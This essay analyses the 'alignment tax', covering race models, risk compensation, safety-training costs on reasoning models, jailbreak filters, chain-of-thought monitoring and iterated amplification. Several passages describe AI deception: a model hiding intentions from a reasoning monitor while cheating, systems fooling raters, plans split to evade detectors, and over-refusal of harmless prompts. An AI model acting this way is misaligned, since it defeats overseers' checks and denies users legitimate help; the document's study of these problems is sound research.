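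The model also includes a case in which the companies publish every capability finding immediately. The alignment tax is unchanged, but no company can get ahead, so they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies keep some research private and publish the rest late, and publication also helps foreign rivals.

Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule to the contest for the prize. That share falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their computation on capability research.

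*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also treats the tax as a delay. Two firms can develop at any speed up to a maximum, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no danger until the leading firm passes the threshold, after which a disaster can end both firms' profits. To stay safe, the firms must slow to the speed of safety progress.

As Christiano's argument would predict, faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to sustain this restraint. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, both may still race when the danger is low enough. The danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a firm that pauses while an equal rival races gives up profit without making anyone safer. The firms may therefore reject even a very small alignment tax because neither expects the other to accept it.

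In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only racing is stable when the danger beyond the threshold is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At levels in between, either can happen. Safety research that raises the threshold faster favours restraint, but research that makes a disaster less likely for firms already beyond it favours racing.

They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the 2013 result that information increases the danger, but the teams in that model choose their safety level only once. These firms can watch each other and react, which is closer to how AI companies compete today.

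Customers and governments can also change the reward for making AI safe. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model competition among AI lineages, which are families of systems that share weights and infrastructure. Aligned systems use some of their resources to help people instead of multiplying. Selection can still favour them if people restore aligned systems first after a failure that affects a whole lineage. The advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems are aligned, or if AI no longer needs human help to recover.

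### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

People may use a safer product in more dangerous ways, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, though it is hard to measure because people may take years to change their behaviour.

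Risk compensation doesn't require competition. Suppose a single developer chooses the capability C of the system it builds. With an amount S of safety research, it avoids a disaster with probability e^(−C/S). Its payoff is C + 1 if it avoids a disaster and 0 if it doesn't, where the 1 is the value of carrying on without AI. The developer's best choice is C = S − 1.

| Safety research (S) | Capability chosen | Chance of avoiding disaster | Same chance if capability can't exceed 3 |
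|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

At a capability of 1, doubling safety research from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 61% to 78%. But the developer also triples capability, so the chance falls to 47%. If capability has an upper limit, as in the last column, further safety research helps once the developer reaches it. Aviation probably followed this pattern. Few people would fly if planes crashed as often as the first prototypes did, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had less to gain by taking new risks.

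Competition can strengthen the effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. The scenario starts with a breakthrough that lets every company align many of its systems with little loss of performance. The companies could use the breakthrough to become safer, but each can also use it to build something more powerful and beat its rivals, and this competition can cancel the whole safety benefit.

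This doesn't happen if the companies are already building systems near the limit of what they can achieve. They can't easily turn extra safety into extra performance, so the risk falls. Safety research may help most when developers care little about safety, because they aren't limiting performance to keep their systems safe. If developers are limiting performance, a small safety improvement may only encourage them to increase it. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk very unlikely in practice, since it requires two restrictive assumptions about how the safety improvement works and how firms win.

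Total risk rises more readily in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), where Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states racing to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The strongest version gives a state its best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides.

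In the safest equilibrium of one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their strongest version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait, and above 20% the leader can wait too. An improvement that lowers the danger of each attempt from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore end the restraint and make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would reduce the risk, because both states would already be deploying their strongest versions.

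Greater enmity never makes the race less dangerous. But it also makes safety research more likely to help, because hostile states will deploy dangerous versions anyway. Stafford and colleagues also find that a state that is behind but still has a good chance of winning may take more risks than it would if it caught up. An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support, since players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponents' earlier actions, as the threat in the two-developer game requires.

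*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, compares safety measures to the chalk that helps a climber grip the rock. If the climber is certain to fall, chalk only makes her fall from higher up. Similarly, a safety measure could do harm if it delayed an AI system's first failure until the system was more powerful. The argument is valid if failure is certain and always worse later. It doesn't apply if the measure might prevent the failure, or if people use the delay to learn how to prevent it.

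Some of the conditions for risk compensation clearly hold for AI. More capable systems bring large rewards, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. It is less clear that fear of disaster is holding developers back. If chips, money and know-how limit them more, safety research would do little to make them less cautious, and a smaller tax should reduce the risk. This probably describes most commercial AI development so far. It fits release decisions less well, since a company may keep a finished model private until it is safe enough to sell. It also fits some military uses badly. Stafford and colleagues note that major powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and partial improvements in safety could persuade them to go ahead.

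Commercial developers may also become more restrained. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of several other American AI companies supported him. If companies slow down because of the danger, cheaper safety will give them a reason to speed up again. An agreement that limited capability directly would prevent this, as the upper limit does in the table's last column. Developers at the limit could use cheaper safety only to reduce risk or save money.

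## What is the tax made of, and how large is it in current models?

Of the competition models described above, Gan's measures the alignment tax mostly in months, Jensen's in computation, and the 2013 race model in capability. In recent experiments on real language models, safety training has lowered scores on reasoning tests by anywhere from zero to about two thirds. One of the best-documented commercial safeguards adds about 1% to the computation needed to run a model.

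### Three kinds of tax and three kinds of contest

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax by when and how a developer incurs it. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent aligning a model, including researchers' time, computation and wages for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pre-trained model into one aligned enough to release.

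Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, the instruction-following models that OpenAI built from its text predictor GPT-3, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He estimated that the work took about nine months the first time and about three months later on, because the team could reuse its data and code. Extra money can shorten such a schedule only so far, since many steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the team can't train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, until it has collected the ratings. Leike also expected that more capable models would need new methods, so the time savings may not last.

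Most of the development cost doesn't depend on the size of the model. Aligning a model ten times larger would take a similar effort, so the tax would be a smaller share of the total. But Leike thought that in practice companies would spend more on aligning a larger model because they had more invested in it.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, makes a similar division from the point of view of the contest. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon. He sketched three futures in which different kinds of competitiveness decide who controls what happens next:

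| Scenario | What happens | What decides the contest |
|---|---|---|
| FOOM | One AI system, or one laboratory's family of systems, improves so fast that its owner can overpower everyone else | Date |
| Gradual Economic Takeover | Over several decades, billions of AI agents come to dominate the world economy | Cost and performance |
| Final Conflict | In a similar economy, powerful factions spend almost ten years trying to outmanoeuvre each other | Performance |

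In the first scenario, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. In the third, each faction needs the best AI advisers it can get, and their price matters much less.

A safety method that is competitive in one kind of contest can therefore lose badly in another. Kokotajlo thought that training state-of-the-art systems to have human values would sacrifice little performance but take a long time to get right, so it would suit a gradual takeover but fail in a FOOM. Systems designed to avoid large impacts on the world might compete well in an ordinary economy, but they would make poor advisers to a leader in the Final Conflict, who needs advice that has a large impact. He offered these judgements as first impressions and noted that most real contests mix all three kinds.

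Companies that sell language models compete largely on cost and performance. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in this market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. He was much less worried about a tax on AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't have to win customers. If this research used 1% as much computation as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. Delay would still matter, because if alignment research fell behind the growth of AI capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause.

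### Lost performance as extra computation

A loss of two points on a benchmark is hard to compare with a bill for computer time. Leike suggested measuring a performance tax by the extra inference compute that would make up for it. If an aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned baseline's performance, the tax is T%.

One way to use more computation is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a person or program picks the best. If the aligned model matches the baseline only when it writes two answers to every question, it needs twice the computation, so the tax is 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. He multiplied four by 10% and got a tax of 40%, which counts all four answers. If only the three extra answers count, as in the best-of-2 example, the tax is 30%.

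The size of the tax also depends on how easily someone can check the answers. For example, the programming assistant completed 90 of 100 tasks before honesty training and 88 after it. Suppose a second attempt at a failed task succeeds one time in six. If an automatic test shows which 12 tasks failed, the company can retry only those and recover two of them for 12% more computation. Without such a test, the assistant would have to attempt all 100 tasks twice and somebody would have to choose between the answers, so the tax for the same two points would be at least 100%.

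Sometimes no amount of computation is enough. If a model refuses every question about medicines, asking it four times won't help. The conversion works best when the model can still do the task but fails more often.

### Extra computation as time

Because AI is getting cheaper, a developer can also express a cost as a delay. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games for Epoch AI, a research group. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A developer whose aligned system costs more than an unaligned one can therefore wait until its own cost has fallen to today's unaligned level. If the aligned system costs M times as much and costs fall F-fold a year, then:

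wait in years = ln M / ln F

A 10% tax makes M equal to 1.1. At the average rate of decline, that is worth about two weeks of progress.

| Cost of the aligned system | Costs fall 75-fold a year | Costs fall 13-fold a year | Costs fall 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 1 day | 1.4 days | 2 days |
| 10% more | 8 days | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Twice as much | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
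| Ten times as much | 6 months | 11 months | 18 months |

The outer columns use Roodman and Bye's estimates for different ages of technology. The cost of a performance level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and wouldn't make a developer's own system cheaper to run.

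The rate also depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another. At the slower rate, a tenfold tax would offset almost two years of progress.

For some purposes, two weeks is negligible. A hospital that can afford an AI system only below a certain price would get the aligned one two weeks later than the unaligned one. But a rival's costs fall too. Suppose an unaligned system does a task for $1.00 and an aligned one does it for $1.10. After a year of 13-fold decline, the prices are 7.7 cents and 8.5 cents, so the aligned system still costs 10% more. A developer competing to be first can ignore the two weeks if its nearest rival is further behind than that. But if it is competing on cost, it has to bear the extra 10% for as long as the competition lasts.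 Wei Dai pointed out to Christiano that a difference of even 1% can decide whether a firm makes a profit.

### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

The first measurements were fairly hopeful. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pre-training text into the later training. Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 studies both found losses mainly in small models.

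In OpenAI's human evaluations, people also preferred, on average, the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A model's computation per word is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so the smaller model gave better answers with less than 1% of the computation. On Leike's scale, that is a large negative tax. But the baseline was again a raw text predictor, which few rivals would sell, and Leike noted that the comparison left out the drawbacks of content restrictions, such as refusals of legitimate requests.

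Later studies start from a stronger baseline, reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) further trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. It tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, a short fixed thought precedes each refusal, while the examples from SafeChain contain long chains of reasoning.

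Before this training, the model averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science, and it gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also lowered the average test score to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model had scored before it was trained to reason at length. SafeChain lowered the test score only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

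Training with DirectRefusal, the more damaging method, took only ten minutes on eight graphics processors, while SafeChain took about fifteen. A developer that considered only the development tax would have chosen the wrong method, though the tax was tiny for both.

Huang and colleagues tested two more reasoning models on the science questions alone and again found that both datasets lowered the score. On a model called LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy by eight points with no gain in safety, as the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

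SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only one point. DeepSeek's own models had written the SafeChain reasoning, so Huang and colleagues guessed that a model loses less when the safety examples resemble its own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the smaller s1.1-7B. Ordinary training with DirectRefusal cut the model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, the score fell only to 48.7%. The share of safe responses rose from 38.3% before any safety training to 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the rewritten ones.

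In the most recent of these studies, *SAVeR²*, the performance tax almost disappears. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and adjusted each training step so that learning about safety would not directly undo learning about reasoning. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. Each study used its own tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

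| Model and safety training | General ability before and after | Safety before and after |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4 → 32.5 | 39.6 → 99.2 |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4 → 56.3 | 39.6 → 69.2 |
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8 → 18.5 | 38.3 → 99.5 |
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal in the model's own words (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8 → 48.7 | 38.3 → 96.3 |
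| DeepSeek 7B (Sun and colleagues) | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
| DeepSeek 14B (Sun and colleagues) | 73.4 → 73.8 | 65.8 → 94.3 |

The changes in general ability in the last two rows are too small to mean much. One of the five general tests is a 30-problem mathematics competition, where one more mistake lowers the average by about 0.7 points, as much as the 7B model lost in total. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a broad test of knowledge.

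However, some of the tax shifted to refusals of harmless prompts, which the general tests don't measure. Sun and colleagues also gave the 7B model harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The original model refused 4.7% of them, and the safety-trained model refused 47.7%. Further training on harmless examples reduced this to 22.3% but lowered the safety score by about three points. The general score of 64.8 seems to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, since the results reported with each figure are identical on the safety tests they share. These prompts are deliberately difficult, and a model would refuse far fewer ordinary requests. Still, a model that won't answer a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose has become less useful to that pharmacist, even if it is as good at algebra as before.

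*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the loss in its definition, under which safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". Sun and colleagues' results don't fit that definition well. The tax seems to depend more on the method and the model than on a fixed trade-off between safety and ability. Training on one safety dataset, STAR-1, lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' tests, but lowered the DeepSeek 7B model's score by only four in Sun and colleagues'.

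These experiments probably overstate what a large company would lose. Most add a short round of safety training to a finished model, whereas a company can mix safety examples with other training and keep adjusting until the losses are small. But the experiments mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a narrower goal than intent alignment, so a model could pass every test and still falsely report that its code works.

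### Filters and monitors

Some safeguards add computation around the model without changing it, so their tax is easier to measure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters that read the conversation and block dangerous material, for example on biological weapons. The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The first prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation. Anthropic then built a version that reduced both problems.

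That version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. The 2026 version increases computation by about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. At the average rate at which AI is getting cheaper, about a month of progress would offset the earlier version's added computation, and a day and a half would offset the 2026 version's.

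*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first replaced the old filters with one that reads each answer together with the question. The new filter was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the old system. The paper then added a less demanding filter in front, so that the second filter had to read only suspicious conversations, which cut the overhead to 28% of the old system's. Finally, it replaced the front filter with a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the model produces anyway while it writes. This cut the overhead to 3.5% of the old system's.

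Testers paid to attack the new system found serious weaknesses less often than in the old one: one in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000. One weakness is too few to give a precise rate, but the comparison gives no sign that Anthropic made the system cheaper by weakening its protection. The new system did need more development work, including more than 1,700 hours of attacks, or roughly ten months of full-time work for one person.

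The fall in refusals is less impressive than the 87% drop Anthropic describes, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the old system for comparison, and it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so against that baseline the new design reduced refusals by about a third. The 1% figure for computation is also for a large model, Claude Opus 4, and the same filter would be a larger share of the cost of running a small one.

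Filters like these prevent misuse, so they count towards the alignment tax only on the looser reading of "alignment". Monitoring a model's reasoning is closer to the original idea, because a second AI system can check the reasoning for signs that the model is cheating or deceiving its user. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that this works much better than monitoring only a model's actions and answers, and that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A developer can therefore run a smaller model for longer to roughly match the ability of a larger model that thinks briefly, and the smaller model's reasoning will be easier to check. This uses more computation in total, and OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

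Here the developer applies Leike's conversion by design, keeping performance equal and taking the whole tax as extra computation. If the smaller model needed 50% more computation, for example, the tax would equal about two months of progress at the 13-fold rate. Users would probably also wait longer for each answer, which may matter little for an overnight research task but a great deal in a phone call.

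OpenAI researchers had already used the same phrase in *CoT Monitoring* for another sacrifice. A model rewarded for reasoning that satisfied a monitor at first became both more capable and better behaved. With too much of this training, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. A developer that wants honest reasoning may therefore have to give up this training and the early improvement it brings. The restriction need not extend to reinforcement learning in general, which *Monitoring Monitorability* found did not materially make reasoning harder to monitor at the largest scale then in use.

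### When lost ability is the aim

Some of what researchers call a tax is not a cost to a developer. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measure how changing one of a model's values affects the others. They asked four language models to judge actions in everyday situations, then used examples in the prompt to make each model favour security more, or favour power, pleasure or excitement less. Their tax measures how strongly ten basic values change together in response.

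We can learn little about competition from these results. Chen and Shen count any linked change as part of the tax, whether or not people would welcome it. A model that comes to give more weight to both security and honesty has incurred a tax in this sense, but it may be just as capable and cheap as before. With prompting, the tax also varied much less than the success of the intervention. It was 0.13 both when a Gemini model shifted by 0.83 in the intended direction and when a GPT model shifted by 0.18 in what seems to have been the wrong direction. The measure is useful to a developer who wants to change one value without disturbing the rest, but it doesn't show how much business an aligned model would lose.

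Lost ability is harder to judge, because the developer may have wanted to lose it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had first removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) found it unusual for a company to describe so openly how it had measured and reduced its model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked the decision to growing fears that AI could make cyberattacks much more common. Moonshot couldn't rely on filters like Anthropic's, because people who download a model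 can run it without them.

The formula that subtracts a model's later score from its earlier one gives Moonshot a tax of 9.5 points, but a safety team would count a fall in this score as success. Huang and colleagues likewise recorded a gain in safety when s1.1-32B stopped giving harmful answers, although the model had also lost the ability to do something that some users wanted.

Whether the 9.5-point loss counts as a tax depends on who is using the model. The loss is meant to keep a tool from criminals, but it also makes the model worse for security teams, who break into their own systems to find flaws before criminals do. Similarly, Leike counted the strict safeguards on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as a performance tax because they got in the way of some legitimate uses. He noted that competitors with fewer safeguards spread more widely, though there are several possible reasons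 for this.

The clearest tax would be damage to other skills. Writing an exploit takes much of the same knowledge as repairing the flaw, so removing material on attacks could also make a model worse at ordinary programming. The hacking score alone doesn't measure this damage, so Moonshot would have to compare the two versions on tasks unrelated to hacking, where any loss would be an unintended tax.

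Even with the lower score, Moonshot's new model is a far better hacker than its predecessor, which scored 33% on the same test, so the cut did not make it harmless. Leike's conversion also suggests that attackers, like security teams, could recover the lost ability with extra computation. The model now fails 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, and it is usually obvious whether an exploit has worked, so a user can tell which tasks to retry. If half of those second attempts succeeded, the score would return to 90.5% for about 19% more computation.

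## How can research reduce the tax?

Research can reduce the alignment tax by improving methods that are easy to align, building safe versions of the methods developers already use, reserving demanding safeguards for the few actions that need them, or finding safeguards that also make a system more useful. Anthropic's 1% filter shows that ordinary engineering can keep the tax small when people can recognise a bad answer. Reducing the tax is harder for systems whose work people can't check, and much of the research focuses on those systems.

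### Starting from methods that are easier to align

A modern language model's reasoning emerges from training, and researchers then have to work out what goals it serves. Some would rather build AI from parts they understand in advance. Minimax, a method used in many chess programs, is a simple example. It looks ahead at each possible move, assumes the opponent will make the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. A programmer can fully explain why it chose a particular move. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute hoped to find similarly clear principles for intelligence in general.

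A system built this way would avoid much of the development tax and the delay before release, because its developers would need fewer tests to establish its aims. But making it perform well would be difficult. Christiano thought it unwise to rely on safety researchers to invent better AI, since they are a small fraction of AI researchers. The success of deep learning also suggests that good reasoning may be too messy to write down as principles, and that systems acquire it best by learning.

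The gap can also widen while researchers work to close it. Suppose the cost of a given result falls 13-fold a year with mainstream methods, but only fourfold with an alternative that attracts less money. The alternative's relative cost then more than triples every year, even though it is improving quickly by most standards.

A safer design might not have to compete at every task. According to Wei Dai, the institute wanted its system to develop the most important abilities before unaligned systems did, so that it could prevent a dangerous one from rapidly improving itself. The institute's system could then be useless for most commercial work, but it would have to develop those abilities first, which is hard for a method that starts behind.

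Other proposals keep the learned network and change what it does. In one called microscope AI, researchers train a powerful network to make predictions but never let it act. They study what it has learned and use the knowledge themselves. This removes the danger of a network that acts on bad aims, but nothing can be done until people have understood the network and made the decisions, so the performance tax would probably be large.

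*The case for a negative alignment tax*, by the software company AE Studio, favors building systems that are alignable from the start over adding restraints later. It suggests copying whatever makes people care about each other, so that an AI system would automatically consider how its decisions affect others. AE Studio suspects that such a design would also be more capable, but presents this as a hope rather than a result.

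### Matching an unaligned benchmark

Christiano's own approach was to begin with the strongest method he could foresee. He would pick a particular AI design, work out how it might cause trouble, and look for a safer variant that was nearly as good. In 2018 he described one of these designs, which he called an unaligned benchmark. It has three parts, which developers train together:

- A policy proposes actions, and a value function estimates how well they will turn out. Both learn roughly as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, by searching ahead and then imitating what the search found.
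- A generative model predicts what the system will observe after it acts.
- A reward function learns from people's ratings to predict how highly they would rate a sequence of actions and its predicted results.

The finished system searches through long sequences of actions for those that people would rate most highly. Christiano thought the system could plausibly outcompete people by a wide margin with very powerful networks.

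He expected it to fail in two ways. Suppose the system runs a company's computers, and its raters judge it by a screen that shows whether they are working. It can earn a high rating by keeping the computers working or by controlling what appears on the screen. The second is often easier, because an image has to satisfy fewer constraints than a real computer network. Raters who understood every action could spot the deception, but a capable system's plans would soon be too complicated for them. Because the system searches for highly rated plans, it would also search for deceptions that nobody notices.

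The other failure can occur even if the ratings are perfect. Many networks would do well in training, and some of them would have learned the wrong goals. A network with a wrong goal may behave well because looking helpful advances that goal. It would get the same ratings as a network that really is helpful, until a situation arose in which their goals led to different actions.

A system that doesn't make long plans might be safe, but it would fall short of the benchmark because it wouldn't match a rival that does. Christiano therefore wanted to keep the learning and the search, but change who judges the plans and how developers check the trained network. He needed a better judge, techniques that reliably eliminated bad behaviour, and a clear enough idea of "bad" to train against. All this had to work without adding much overhead.

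His proposal for the better judge was iterated amplification. It works as follows:

1. Developers train a model to answer questions about as well as a person can in a short time.
2. A person takes a harder question, breaks it into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the model, and combines their answers.
3. Developers train a new model to produce the combined answer directly.
4. They repeat the process, using the new model as the assistant.

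Suppose the person always asks ten smaller questions. After one round, the new model imitates one person with ten assistants, or 11 short pieces of human thought. After two rounds it imitates 111 pieces, and after three 1,111. If the training works, the model still needs only about as much computation as it takes to give one ordinary answer. The method therefore moves most of the work of careful judgement from use to training, which makes the performance tax smaller but leaves a development tax. In a variant, the person and assistants rate the new model's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy.

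Some questions may not break into smaller ones that a person can handle, and the training in step 3 may introduce errors or bad aims that the next round builds on. If each round kept 98% of the previous model's reliability, ten rounds would leave 82%. Developers could add more checks to each round, but that would raise the tax the method was supposed to avoid.

### Is competitive aligned AI possible?

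Christiano wanted a recipe that could take the products of a whole research programme, such as its hardware, networks and training methods, and turn them into an aligned system about as good as anything else the programme could produce. This was more ambitious than making a safe version of one design. He expected such recipes to exist for some programmes but not others.

In the discussion where he argued that complex values make a system more complex, Dai pointed out a gap in this plan. Even if two research programmes each had a recipe, someone could combine their products into a powerful system that had none. Dai thought that saying anything useful about competition required treating all the world's AI research as a single programme. Christiano replied that he would make the first method work, then the second, and then the combination, starting with the combinations people were most likely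 to use. He expected many combinations to cause no new problems. But this means that researchers have to keep up with every important change in AI, so the development tax would never end.

Christiano had also found an obstacle. A translation system could build a detailed model of how people judge translations, then search for the translation with the highest predicted rating. He did not know how to make an aligned system that would match such a system, and wrote that this could well be an "insurmountable obstruction" to his most ambitious goal.

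He still thought the general question was open. He expected an aligned system to cost more to run, but found increases of 0.1% and 1,000% both quite plausible. Dai agreed that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among possible systems, so he did not expect anyone to prove them impossible. He expected them to need much more time and money for many small, untidy reasons, and research aimed at either a general solution or a clear proof of failure could easily miss such a problem.

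### What became of iterated amplification

No company is known to have built a leading model by following Christiano's full procedure, but its main ideas have become part of a wider field called scalable or amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists iterated amplification in this field alongside AI critics, debates between models, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles.

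The same paper describes a recent test of the central assumption that people can judge a hard case by dividing it up. Delegating parts of the task helped with factual questions and reading comprehension, but failed completely at detecting deception. The answers to the smaller questions showed what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Helpers checking the programming assistant might correctly report which files it changed, which tests it ran and what its summary said. The overseer can still miss the lie if nobody asks whether the summary hides a failed test.

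This is a serious result for intent alignment, because bad intentions are often visible only in how the parts of a job fit together. But it comes from only one way of dividing the work. A person who knew about the problem could include the original question with every smaller one, though each helper would then have more to read. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* treats it as an open question which tasks people can usefully divide.

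Christiano moved on to a different problem, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 he described research into a new kind of proof system meant to explain why a model behaves as it does. Such an explanation could help with the failure that ratings can't detect, in which a network behaves well in training for the wrong reasons. It would also add to the alignment tax, since someone has to find and check an explanation for each new model.

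Companies still use a looser form of the repeated cycle, in which existing models rate, test and monitor new ones without requiring a person to divide every question into parts. Supporters see this as amplification, with each aligned model helping to align a slightly more capable successor. This adds little expense because the company already has the older model. But it gives up the original argument for safety, that every judgement could be traced back to steps a person would endorse.

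### Using expensive safeguards only where they matter

A safety method that would be prohibitively expensive to use for every action may be affordable if developers use it for only a few. Ozzie Gooen, who founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, made this argument in June 2026, noting that people usually object to expensive methods as if developers had to apply them to everything an AI system does. If a system uses a method that costs 100 times as much for only 0.1% of its actions, its total cost rises by roughly 10%.

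If f is the share of ordinary computation that gets the special treatment, and M is the number of times more it then costs, the total increases by:

f × (M − 1)

| Share treated (f) | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost | 1,000 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% | 999% |

The share of critical actions has to be measured by how much computation they use. If critical actions are only 0.1% of all actions but each takes ten times as long as an ordinary one, they make up about 1% of the computation, and the same 100-fold increase in computation for them nearly doubles the total.

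The extra money could pay for several models to check each other's work, or for a separate model that developers have examined unusually closely. Gooen thought that much or most of the available safety benefit might come from the small share of tasks, less than 1%, that carry a risk of catastrophe. If so, researchers shouldn't dismiss a very safe method just because it is very expensive.

The developer must first find those tasks, however, and false alarms are expensive. Suppose one action in 1,000 is critical and all actions normally cost the same. A detector catches 95% of the critical actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The developer would then spend 100 times the normal amount on about 11 actions in 1,000, more than doubling the total cost. To keep the increase near 20%, the detector could flag only about one harmless action in 1,000. Either way, one critical action in twenty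 would get no extra protection. A misaligned system might make the problem worse by splitting a dangerous plan into steps that each look routine.

Developers can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what each system may access. Gooen compared this approach to company bank accounts, where a few trusted employees have direct access and everyone else has to send them a request. Similarly, an ordinary AI agent might have no permission to change an important database and have to ask a slower, more expensive agent to do it. The company then doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action, as long as all of them require permissions the ordinary agent doesn't have.

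Gooen also expected customers to use a more reliable agent for some of their most important work, even at 100 times the price. That is likely when the customer would bear the loss, as with a bank's own records, but less likely when most of the harm would fall on other people. On the developers' side, Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that developers don't necessarily spend their safety budgets on the measures that give the most protection, though people commonly assume they do.

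Selective use saves more money than time. Making a rare action 100 times as expensive barely raises the average cost, but a two-week check on the final step of a project delays the whole project by two weeks. Selective use therefore helps more when developers compete on price than when they race to be first.

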